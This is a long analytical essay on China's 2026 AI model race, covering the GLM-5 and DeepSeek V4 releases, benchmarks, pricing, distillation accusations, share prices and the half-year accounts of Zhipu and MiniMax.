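Some people saw the demand for GLM-5 as part of a wider move towards Chinese models. In late February, Chinese models accounted for more than 35% of use on OpenRouter, up from 10% a year earlier, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026). Kimi and MiniMax led among the Chinese models.

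Nikkei Asia called this a share of the "global market", which is too broad because OpenRouter counts only requests made through its own marketplace. It misses programmers who buy directly from a developer, including everyone on the GLM Coding Plan, and people who use consumer apps such as ChatGPT or Doubao. It also misses companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, so it probably understates the use of Chinese models. On the other hand, OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so its users may care more about price than most.

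OpenRouter's rankings are also based on tokens, and cheap models can process many tokens for little money. On SWE-rebench, a million tokens cost about $0.86 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.35 with GLM-5 and $0.06 with M2.5. As a rough estimate, if 35% of tokens went to Chinese models and the rest cost as much as Opus 4.6's, the Chinese models would account for 18% of spending at GLM-5's cost and less than 4% at M2.5's. Many American models are cheaper than Opus, so the real share of spending could be higher, but it was probably well below 35%.

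Even so, a rise from 10% to 35% in a year is large, and the data had much the same limits at both dates, so programmers on OpenRouter really were giving Chinese models more of their work. It is less clear how much GLM-5 contributed, because the figure covers all Chinese models and Zhipu had released GLM-5 only about a week earlier.

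## DeepSeek's absence in February and its V4 model in April

DeepSeek was still selling V3.2, its model from the previous year, while programmers were trying GLM-5 and M2.5. Its only visible change during the launch season was to its chatbot. According to AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service*, an official assistant told a group of developers that DeepSeek was testing a new model structure on its website and app. The structure could take in 1 million tokens at once, up from 128,000. The test reportedly began on 11 February, the day GLM-5 first became available.

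The assistant added that the API would stay on V3.2 with the old limit, so the change did not help programmers using DeepSeek's models in their own software, the customers Zhipu and MiniMax wanted. But when users asked the chatbot what it was, its reply mentioned a million-token context window, and ChinaTalk thought it might be an early version of V4.

### Release dates that came and went

DeepSeek does not seem to have publicly promised V4 for February. Journalists got the dates from unnamed sources, and the first two were wrong. After The Information's mid-February date passed, the Financial Times reported that V4 would come out in the first week of March, as TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) noted. That would have been around the start of the Two Sessions, China's annual parliamentary meetings.

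The name "V4 Lite" appeared on DeepSeek's website on 9 March. Two anonymous models, Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha, also appeared on OpenRouter, where Pony Alpha had been a month earlier, and some people speculated that they were early versions of V4. Nobody had claimed them by the time TechBriefly's *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent Hunyuan AI model set for April launch* (2026) moved V4's expected release date to April.

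On 10 April, the news agency AFP still described V4 as "nowhere in sight" in a story carried by TechCentral.ie. The same day, GMT8 Press' *Liang Wenfeng internally announced that DeepSeek V4 will be released* (2026) reported a claim that DeepSeek's founder had told staff to expect the model in late April. DeepSeek did release a preview of V4 on Friday 24 April, 72 days after the chatbot test began.

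The Financial Times's sources had also expected V4 to generate images and video, but DeepSeek was still working on adding such abilities when it released the preview. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* called the April date deliberate, about a year after R1. R1 was 15 months old by then, however, so the release was not close to its anniversary.

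### Why V4 took until April

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have explained the timing. The possible reasons come from the press and from the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Press reports mostly linked DeepSeek's absence in February to its work with Huawei. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), which relied on a story in The Information, DeepSeek had spent months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer. DeepSeek also gave Huawei an early version several weeks before release, but didn't give one to American chipmakers, which would normally get it.

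This work could easily have taken a long time, because V4 uses new kinds of attention and each needs its own low-level programs on each type of chip. But it doesn't fully explain the delay. Zhipu had GLM-5 running on seven Chinese chip platforms around its launch, though GLM-5 used an attention method that was already public. DeepSeek could also have released V4 for Nvidia chips first and added support for Huawei's later, unless it wanted V4 to run on Huawei chips at launch.

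DeepSeek's own report gives a different reason to expect delays. The company says it faced "notable instability challenges" in training V4. A model's error should fall fairly steadily during training, but V4's sometimes jumped, and returning to an earlier saved version did not prevent further jumps. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. It fixed them by capping those values and, when a jump occurred, by having the router temporarily use slightly older parameters than the rest of the model. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either fix works.

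These problems fit the South China Morning Post's January report that training was running late, but DeepSeek doesn't say how many weeks of delay they caused. The chatbot test puts a rough limit on the delay. DeepSeek lengthened V4's training texts in steps and reached 1 million tokens only in the last step. If the chatbot was running an early V4, at least one of the two versions must have nearly finished its basic training by 11 February. That would leave about ten weeks for later training and the work on chips. But the test may have used the smaller version, while the larger one was further behind in training.

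A shortage of chips for running V4 may have added to the delay. At launch, DeepSeek attributed the larger version's price to limited high-end computing capacity, according to Digital Pakistan. The Huawei explanation and the training trouble probably both contributed to the delay. More press reports support the Huawei explanation, but the training trouble is better documented because DeepSeek described it itself.

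#### The chips used for training

Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. In the technical report, DeepSeek says it tested one method, for overlapping computation with communication between chips, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, but it reports the resulting speed-up for running models, not for training them.

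According to Quartz (2026), Huawei said its chips were used in V4's training, but the share is unknown. An unnamed American official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the US bans from export to China. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek used different chips for different stages of training.

### The two models

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, both open-weight.

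| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Launch price per million tokens written | $3.48 | $0.28 |
| Computing per token, compared with V3.2 | 27% | 10% |
| Memory for earlier tokens, compared with V3.2 | 10% | 7% |

The last two rows apply to a text of 1 million tokens, and the savings are smaller for shorter texts. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5 but only about 20% more active parameters. In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) said he thought it was the largest open-weight model yet. Few people could run it at home because it is 865 gigabytes.

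#### How V4 handles a million tokens

DSA, the attention method GLM-5 adopted from DeepSeek, still has to score every earlier token to select the few the model will attend to. V4 first shortens the list of earlier tokens, in one of two ways depending on the layer.

In about half the layers, V4 merges the stored numbers for every 4 tokens into one entry. It then uses DSA to choose the most relevant entries, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash. DeepSeek calls this Compressed Sparse Attention. Nearly all the other layers use Heavily Compressed Attention, which merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of the entries. For a text of 1 million tokens, that gives:

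1,000,000 ÷ 4 = 250,000 entries to score, of which V4-Pro keeps 1,024

1,000,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 7,800 entries, all kept

The indexer therefore scores a quarter as many entries in half as many layers, which is about an eighth of the scoring DSA would need if every layer used it. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent tokens tend to matter most.

The memory saving may be even more useful than the computing saving. V4-Pro needs about as much memory for a million-token session as V3.2 needed for 100,000 tokens. A similar saving would have helped Zhipu in February.

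Compression loses some detail. On MRCR, a test of finding particular passages in a long text, V4's results are stable up to about 128,000 tokens and then decline. At 1 million tokens V4-Pro scored 83.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.3) but behind Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9).

DeepSeek also changed the later stages of its training to be more like Zhipu's. For V4, it replaced V3.2's single round of reinforcement learning by training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then having one model learn from more than ten of them. GLM-5's training ended with a similar stage. Zhipu compared only the probability of the token actually written, which takes fewer computing resources, but DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so it compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens. DeepSeek credits earlier researchers for the general idea, so the similarity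 doesn't mean that it copied Zhipu.

### V4 against the other Chinese models

By late April, V4 was competing with newer models than those of the launch season. Zhipu had released GLM-5.1 on 7 April, and Moonshot had moved on to Kimi K2.6. The table gives some of DeepSeek's results, with V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Scores are percentages except for GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings.

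| Test | V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 57.9 | 38.1 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 37.7 | 34.7 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 38.3 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 55.4 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 57.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.2 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
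| BrowseComp | 83.4 | 79.3 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 1,554 | 1,535 | 1,482 | 1,619 |

V4-Pro beat GLM-5.1 on 15 of the 17 tests where both have a score, and Kimi K2.6 on 15 of 19. Its large leads were in factual knowledge and mathematics. In coding, the main focus of the February launches, V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 were nearly level, and both GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 beat V4-Pro on SWE-bench Pro. V4-Pro led GLM-5.1 by 19 points on office work, which means it should win about 53% of comparisons between the two.

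V4-Pro also fixed 80.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. In February, MiniMax had reported 80.2% for M2.5, which has about a seventh as many parameters. The difference is only two bugs out of 500, and the companies used different setups, so M2.5 might score higher if both models were tested the same way. Readers of MiniMax's announcement would not have seen DeepSeek's score as a major advance.

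DeepSeek left some scores for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 blank because their APIs "were too busy" to respond. Zhipu's capacity problems evidently continued after February.

DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro's reasoning fell slightly short of two American models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and placed itself about three to six months behind the best models.

### The price cut

At launch, V4-Pro was not especially cheap for a Chinese model. Its output cost slightly more than GLM-5's had in February ($3.20) and slightly less than Kimi's ($4). OpenAI, however, charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for the same number of tokens.

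Within days DeepSeek offered a 75% discount on V4-Pro, and in late May it made the lower price permanent. The API then cost between 0.025 and 6 yuan per million tokens, or about $0.0035 to $0.83, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). The top price, presumably for output, was lower than the $1.20 that MiniMax had charged for M2.5.

The lowest price is presumably for cached tokens. Rereading 1.8 million tokens during a long task would cost less than a cent at that rate, compared with $0.36 at GLM-5's launch price.

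### Reception

Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) concluded that V4 had "landed flat". The research firm thought V4 clearly trailed the best American models and wasn't obviously better than its Chinese competitors. But it counted V4 as progress for China, since DeepSeek had published methods that other Chinese companies could use to reduce the number of chips they need or switch away from Nvidia. Willison was more impressed and described V4 as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".

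Three specialists disagreed about V4's importance in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Chris McGuire thought V4 was probably the best Chinese model by a narrow margin, and saw no sign that China was catching up. Jessica Brandt also considered it an incremental advance. Michael Horowitz thought it was a mistake to focus on who had the best model. A second-best model that is cheap and open can spread widely, particularly in poorer countries. Horowitz expected the country that puts AI to use fastest to gain the most from it.

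McGuire mainly objected that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers, so its price was irrelevant for the time being. This is a good reason to doubt DeepSeek's prospects as a business, but it is weaker against Horowitz's argument, because V4 is open-weight and companies with spare chips can run it themselves. McGuire also wrote that V4-Pro cost more than Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. This doesn't match Gordon's output price for Kimi, and DeepSeek's discount soon made the comparison out of date.

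Investors reacted very differently to V4 than they had to DeepSeek in January 2025, when Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value in a day. Gordon reported that V4 affected Chinese shares most. SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong, while Zhipu and MiniMax each fell by more than 9%. This time investors seem to have focused on which Chinese companies would gain or lose, rather than on how many chips the world would need.

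### The distillation accusations

V4 also came out during an argument over how Chinese developers trained their models. In a memo sent to the US House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February, the day Zhipu formally announced GLM-5, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, that is, training its own models on their outputs. OpenAI also accused it of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work (Taipei Times, 2026).

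OpenAI claimed that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions by using other companies' services to hide their origin. It also said DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect its models' answers automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

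Anthropic made a similar accusation the same month against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Just Security reported that the three had allegedly used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic did not accuse Zhipu. Horowitz later overstated DeepSeek's part by attributing all of these accounts to it. In written testimony in April, Yusuf Mahmood noted that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

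The American government took up the complaint on 23 April, the day before V4's release. In a memo, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American technology. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless" and a smear.

OpenAI and Anthropic can see their own account records, and their claims are specific enough to take seriously. But outsiders can't check the claims, and both companies would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. The claims also don't show how much distillation helped. The 16 million exchanges, split among three companies, would total 32 billion tokens if each had 2,000, or about 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. A small amount of good data can still make a large difference late in training, when a model learns how to answer questions and use tools. McGuire's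 estimate that distillation saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions of dollars or more could be right, but it came without a calculation.

DeepSeek may have replied indirectly in its technical report. Above a table comparing V4 with Claude models on DeepSeek's own programming tasks, the company says it included outside models "strictly for evaluation purposes". The distillation described in the report uses DeepSeek's own specialist models as teachers.

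### Whether the February launches hurt V4

If other companies released models in February to get ahead of V4, they may have hoped to use up public interest in Chinese AI or win customers before DeepSeek could. V4's muted reception looks at first like evidence that releasing early worked.

DeepSeek released V4 in April, ten weeks after the February launches, and reviewers compared it mainly with GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same week. These three models probably took more attention from DeepSeek than anything released in February.

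V4 was also less surprising than R1. DeepSeek had claimed that R1 matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at about a twenty-seventh of the price. It said V4 was a few months behind the leading models, and V4's output cost about a seventh as much as Anthropic's at launch. Investors had also had more than a year to get used to good, cheap Chinese models. V4 would probably have had a quiet reception even if Zhipu and MiniMax had released nothing in February.

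The evidence on customers is more mixed. The price cut in May is the best sign that DeepSeek was struggling to win them. A company that is short of chips has little reason to charge less unless it gets more chips or finds fewer customers than it expected. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) described the cut as an escalation of competition with other developers. But DeepSeek had said at launch that it expected to lower V4-Pro's price later in the year as Huawei made more chips. It did not say whether better supply was the reason for the cut.

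The falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares, however, suggest that the February launches had not secured the two companies' customers. If they had, investors should have had less to fear from V4. One day of trading is weak evidence, but the fear was reasonable because programmers can easily switch models. An early launch therefore wins customers only until a better or cheaper model comes along. Figures on how many GLM-5 and M2.5 users moved to V4 would be much stronger evidence.

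The February models may still have weakened the reaction to V4 by getting people used to strong Chinese models. But GLM-5 would have done that just as well in March. Zhipu released the model 71 days before V4, so the company could have waited until after the holiday, or spent another month on development, and still been first.

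## Share prices, company accounts and later models

Zhipu's shares rose 29% on 12 February, the day the company formally announced GLM-5. The third common claim about the season is that the February launches reshaped competition among Chinese developers. It was much too early to judge this at the time. Better evidence came later, when Zhipu and MiniMax published accounts for the first half of 2026 and all the main developers released newer models.

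### Share prices

Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.2 each in January. On 12 February they rose by as much as 42% before closing at HK$402, according to *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (Lv, 2026). They reached HK$725 on Friday 20 February, the first trading day after the holiday, and fell about 23% the following Monday.

The fall came just after Zhipu's apology for the February shortage, which may have worried investors. But the price had risen 80% in three trading days, so some shareholders probably sold simply to take profits. A 23% fall from HK$725 would leave the shares at about HK$560, still 39% above their close on 12 February.

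MiniMax's shares also rose, gaining about 40% in the week of the two releases, while Zhipu's more than doubled, according to Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026). Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK as optimism over Chinese AI* (2026) reported that MiniMax did better the next Monday. The table adds later moves from Lee of The Bamboo Works, 东方财富网's *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), along with the falls after V4's release.

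| Period in 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 February | about +120% | about +40% |
| 16 February | +4.7% | +25% |
| 24 April, when DeepSeek released V4 | more than −9% | more than −9% |
| About two weeks after 29 May | more than −40% | more than −40% |
| 15 July | +8% | +13% |
| 15 October | more than −10% | more than −10% |
| 2 December, during the morning | more than −10% | more than −3% |
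| 4 December, during the morning | +20% | +48% |

The two companies' shares moved in the same direction on every day in the table. Journalists are more likely to write about days when both move sharply, so the table exaggerates the pattern. Even so, investors seem to have treated the two companies largely as one bet on Chinese AI developers.

#### How much of the February rise came from GLM-5

Zhipu's shares started rising before the formal announcement. They gained about 120% over the week to reach Friday's high of HK$492, so they began the week at about HK$224. They later rose 29% to HK$402, so they had closed at about HK$312 on 11 February, a gain of nearly 40% in three days. GLM-5 may still explain part of that early gain, since programmers were already trying Pony Alpha and had good evidence that it was Zhipu's.

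JPMorgan also began covering Zhipu that week and named it and MiniMax its top picks. A large bank's first recommendation can attract buyers regardless of what the company has just released. JPMorgan expected Zhipu's shares to reach HK$400 by the end of the year, but they passed that price on 12 February.

Very few Zhipu shares were available to buy, which made the price more volatile. The US$560 million of shares the company had sold in January made up only about 8.5% of it, and more than two-thirds went to cornerstone investors, who in Hong Kong normally agree not to sell for six months. If earlier shareholders couldn't sell either, less than 3% of the company was available to trade. At HK$402 a share, that was worth about $650 million, out of about $23 billion for the whole company, so a fairly small amount of buying could move the price.

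Bloomberg also cited the expected DeepSeek release and Zhipu's plan to list in Shanghai as reasons for the rise. The listing plan looks like a weaker explanation in hindsight, because shares in both Zhipu and MiniMax plunged when the companies later announced their mainland listing plans, according to TMTPost's *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*.

GLM-5 probably contributed to Zhipu's share price rise, because Zhipu's shares rose about three times as much as MiniMax's that week and the broader Hang Seng Tech Index hardly moved. But MiniMax also released a model that week, so the difference between the two rises doesn't measure GLM-5's effect.

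Zhipu's shares kept rising in the spring and reached HK$1,993 on 29 May, more than 17 times the issue price. By then Zhipu was worth more than MiniMax, a reversal the South China Morning Post was reporting by June. At their listings, MiniMax had been worth about $14 billion and Zhipu $9 billion, according to Xu in *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions*.

### The half-year accounts

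Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* and MiniMax's filing of the same title give firmer evidence because they record what customers paid. In the table, gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, mostly computing for these companies. The margins and research ratios are calculated from the filings.

| | Zhipu, first half of 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
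|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| Share from API and platform services | 15.2% | 86.5% | 30.3% | 63.4% |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Research spending as a multiple of revenue | 8.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752 million yuan | 1,964 million yuan | $139 million | $293 million |

Zhipu's revenue grew 400% and MiniMax's 283%. At the exchange rate Zhipu uses, its revenue rose from about $28 million to $142 million, taking it from slightly behind MiniMax to clearly ahead. DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish comparable accounts, so revenue can't be compared across all the Chinese developers.

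#### Why Zhipu's margin fell

All of Zhipu's growth came from API and open-platform sales, which rose from 29 million yuan to 825 million. Sales of models installed on clients' own machines fell by a fifth. Management says it cut back this business on purpose and that some clients moved to the cloud.

Installed models had been the profitable part. Their gross margin was 59.1% in the first half of 2025, while the cloud business lost slightly on each sale, with a margin of −0.4%. If both margins had stayed the same while the sales mix changed, the company's overall margin would have been:

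0.865 × (−0.4%) + 0.135 × 59.1% ≈ 7.6%

The actual figure was 26.4% because the cloud margin rose sharply, to 24.6%. The drop from 50% looks worse than it was because it came from Zhipu selling far more of its less profitable cloud services.

This margin is hard to reconcile with management's statements that the average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and the announcement in late summer, and that the cost of processing a token fell 80%. In 2025 the cloud business spent about 81 yuan for every 100 it earned. With those changes in price and cost, the same usage would have cost about 16 yuan and earned 200, a margin of 92%. Most of the improvement may have come after June, or the cost figure may cover only some of the models or chips.

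#### MiniMax's margin

MiniMax credits better infrastructure for the rise in its gross margin from 12.1% to 17.9%. But its margin for all of 2025 was 25.4%, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). Subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year figures gives second-half revenue of $48.6 million and gross profit of $16.4 million, a margin of about 34%.

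The margin nearly halved between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while revenue grew 2.4 times. MiniMax may have accepted less profit to gain customers, which would fit its low prices in February. Its consumer apps, which may earn more on each sale than the API, also shrank as a share of sales.

About 61% of MiniMax's revenue came from outside mainland China, but revenue grew more than fivefold in mainland China, compared with just over threefold elsewhere. Demand from programmers abroad looking for cheaper models therefore explains only part of MiniMax's growth in the first half.

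#### Zhipu's financing

Zhipu spent 2.131 billion yuan on research in the first half, more than twice its revenue. It had about 4 billion yuan in cash at the end of June, enough to cover about a year of losses at the first-half rate.

Zhipu completed a financing of about $5 billion in September, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). About $2 billion came from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The total would pay for nearly eight years of research at the first-half spending rate, though Zhipu plans to use it for larger models and more computing.

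Even a partly speculative rally could strengthen Zhipu, because a high share price let the company raise money for chips and research while giving up little ownership. At January's issue price, $2 billion of new shares would have equalled 30% of the company. At ten times that price, within the range where the shares traded in mid-June, it would be about 3%.

### From GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.4

GLM-5.1, released in April, was the same size as GLM-5. Zhipu said the model could work on one task for up to eight hours, trying an approach, checking the result and changing its strategy. It cost $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, up from $1.00 and $3.20 for GLM-5.

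GLM-5.2 reached Coding Plan subscribers on 13 June, and Zhipu released its weights a few days later. The context window grew from 200,000 tokens to 1 million. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that the model scored 51 on version 4.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, 11 points more than GLM-5.1. Its size and token prices stayed the same, but it generated 43,000 tokens per task instead of 26,000, so part of the improvement came from longer answers, which cost users more.

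American programmers praised the model, and some people called it a new "DeepSeek moment", Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*. Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, used it all day and called it the first open model good enough to be a "daily driver". His praise is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how many other programmers switched to it.

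GLM-5.2 also came out at a good time, the day after Anthropic shelved its most advanced public model, Claude Fable 5, to comply with an American order that blocked foreign users. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) described Chinese companies as trying to win customers put off by high American prices, and the GLM Coding Plan cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% on 15 June, more than on the day it announced GLM-5, but soon lost part of the gain.

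GLM-5.3 followed in August. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Zhipu credited the improvement to further training after the base model was finished. Zhipu considers the comparison close to a controlled experiment because the architecture and number of parameters stayed the same. However, the 50% gain was on Zhipu's own coding test, which the extra training may have suited particularly well.

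In the same month, Zhipu tested a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the name Ox Alpha. Zhipu says it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, or about 10 trillion a day. That daily average is roughly 260 times Pony Alpha's first-day total, though the two counts may not cover the same platforms.

Zhipu added GLM-5.4 to its Coding Plan on 23 November. Unlike GLM-5, it can read images, but Zhipu had not yet published test results or the number of parameters, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). It is the company's first flagship to use a "Loop Transformer", which runs the same layers more than once to add computation without adding many parameters. The API opened on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

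Zhipu's shares fell more than 10% during that morning's trading. Flagship releases had coincided with a 29% rise in February and a fall in December, so a release doesn't determine which way the shares move.

### The order among Chinese developers

GLM-5 ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both released by late April, scored higher than Zhipu's GLM-5.1 on version 4.1 of the index. Zhipu regained first place with GLM-5.2 in June.

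Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October. The new version has harder tests, and private questions or answers account for 60% of the score, so companies have less chance to train on them. The scores below can be compared only within a column. GLM-5.3, for example, scored 60 on version 4.1.1 and 32 on version 5.

| Developer | June, version 4.1 | October, version 5 |
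|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 43 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 44 | V4.1 Flash: 32 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2: 51 | GLM-5.3: 32 |
| MiniMax | M3: 44 | No score given |
| Alibaba | No score given | No score given |
| ByteDance | No score given | No score given |

In four months, Moonshot rose from last among the four companies with June scores to 14 points ahead of Zhipu and DeepSeek. As of October, it had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Among models already available to download, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's tied for first with 32, so any open-weight model from Alibaba or MiniMax in the comparison scored no higher.

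ByteDance is harder to place because it keeps its main models closed. Its Doubao chatbot had the most users of any chatbot in China both before the launch season and in September, so the February launches don't seem to have changed which consumer app leads the market.

The October ranking is slightly out of date because GLM-5.4 and MiniMax's much larger M4 came out afterwards. Yicai reported that Zhipu might release a 3-trillion-parameter model in December.

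The Chinese companies were also further behind the best American models than an earlier version had shown. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, 12 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro and 26 more than GLM-5.3. On version 4.3, the best model had led the best open-weight model by only three points. Kimi K3.1 Pro did beat every American model on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, completing 67% of the tasks.

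### Whether February was the turning point

The top position among Chinese developers changed hands several times after February, so the launches did not settle their ranking. The launches could still have been a turning point for Zhipu, which overtook MiniMax in revenue and went from mainly installing models for clients to mainly selling access to them.

The timing seems to support this. API sales rose from 26.3% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025 to 86.5% in the half-year that included GLM-5's release. But that half-year also included GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, and Zhipu doesn't publish revenue by model or month.

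The release dates allow a rough estimate. GLM-5 was Zhipu's flagship from day 42 to day 96 of the year. Management says that token use on the platform grew about 40-fold between the beginning of the year and the late-summer announcement, a period of about 242 days. If use grew at a constant rate g, then:

g = ln(40) ÷ 242 ≈ 0.0152 per day

The share of the half-year's tokens that customers used while GLM-5 was the flagship would be:

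(e^(96g) − e^(42g)) ÷ (e^(181g) − 1) ≈ 16%

The table applies the same method to the other models and compares the results with what constant use would give.

| Flagship | Days in the first half of 2026 | Share of tokens if use had been constant | Share of tokens with steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 23% | 6% |
| GLM-5 | 54 | 30% | 16% |
| GLM-5.1 | 70 | 39% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15 | 8% | 22% |

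Growth wasn't perfectly steady, since use jumped in February and probably again with Ox Alpha in August. But even if use had been constant, less than a third of the tokens would have come while GLM-5 was the flagship. Its share of API revenue was probably lower still, because GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 cost more.

How much GLM-5 contributed is still unclear, because customers who joined in February may have stayed and used GLM-5.1 in May. If most did, GLM-5 also contributed to some of the later sales. Zhipu could show whether this happened by reporting how much of its May and June revenue came from customers who joined in February.

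Growth was also fast before GLM-5. Management says that API calls grew about sevenfold in the second half of 2025, or roughly 38% a month. The 40-fold increase in tokens in 2026 works out to about 59% a month. The first figure measures calls and the second measures tokens, but together they suggest that growth sped up in 2026.

Zhipu's paying daily users increased about sevenfold from the start of the year, while token use grew about 40-fold, so use per paying customer rose nearly sixfold. This is consistent with customers giving agents longer jobs, a change that extended well beyond Zhipu. MiniMax's platform revenue grew eightfold over the year, and The Standard's *China’s MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* linked the company's growth to surging demand for cheaper Chinese models. But MiniMax also released a model in February, so its growth is not enough to separate the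 effect of the Lunar New Year season from that of worldwide demand.

Zhipu also needed far more computing power to meet this demand. It was already short of chips in February, and on the steady-growth estimate, use in mid-June was six to seven times as high as on the day it announced GLM-5. Without more chips, it could hardly have served those customers, and better models would mostly have made the queues longer. By the time it published its accounts, it was running models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips.

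Later models, more chips and demand for coding agents therefore probably account for most of Zhipu's growth in the first half. But GLM-5 made the later models easier to build. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 kept its size, and GLM-5.3 added more training to the same base as GLM-5.2. Zhipu improved its flagship three times in about six months without making it larger. Zhipu also learned in February that it could charge more. About half of the rise in its input price between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 came with GLM-5, and customers kept buying.
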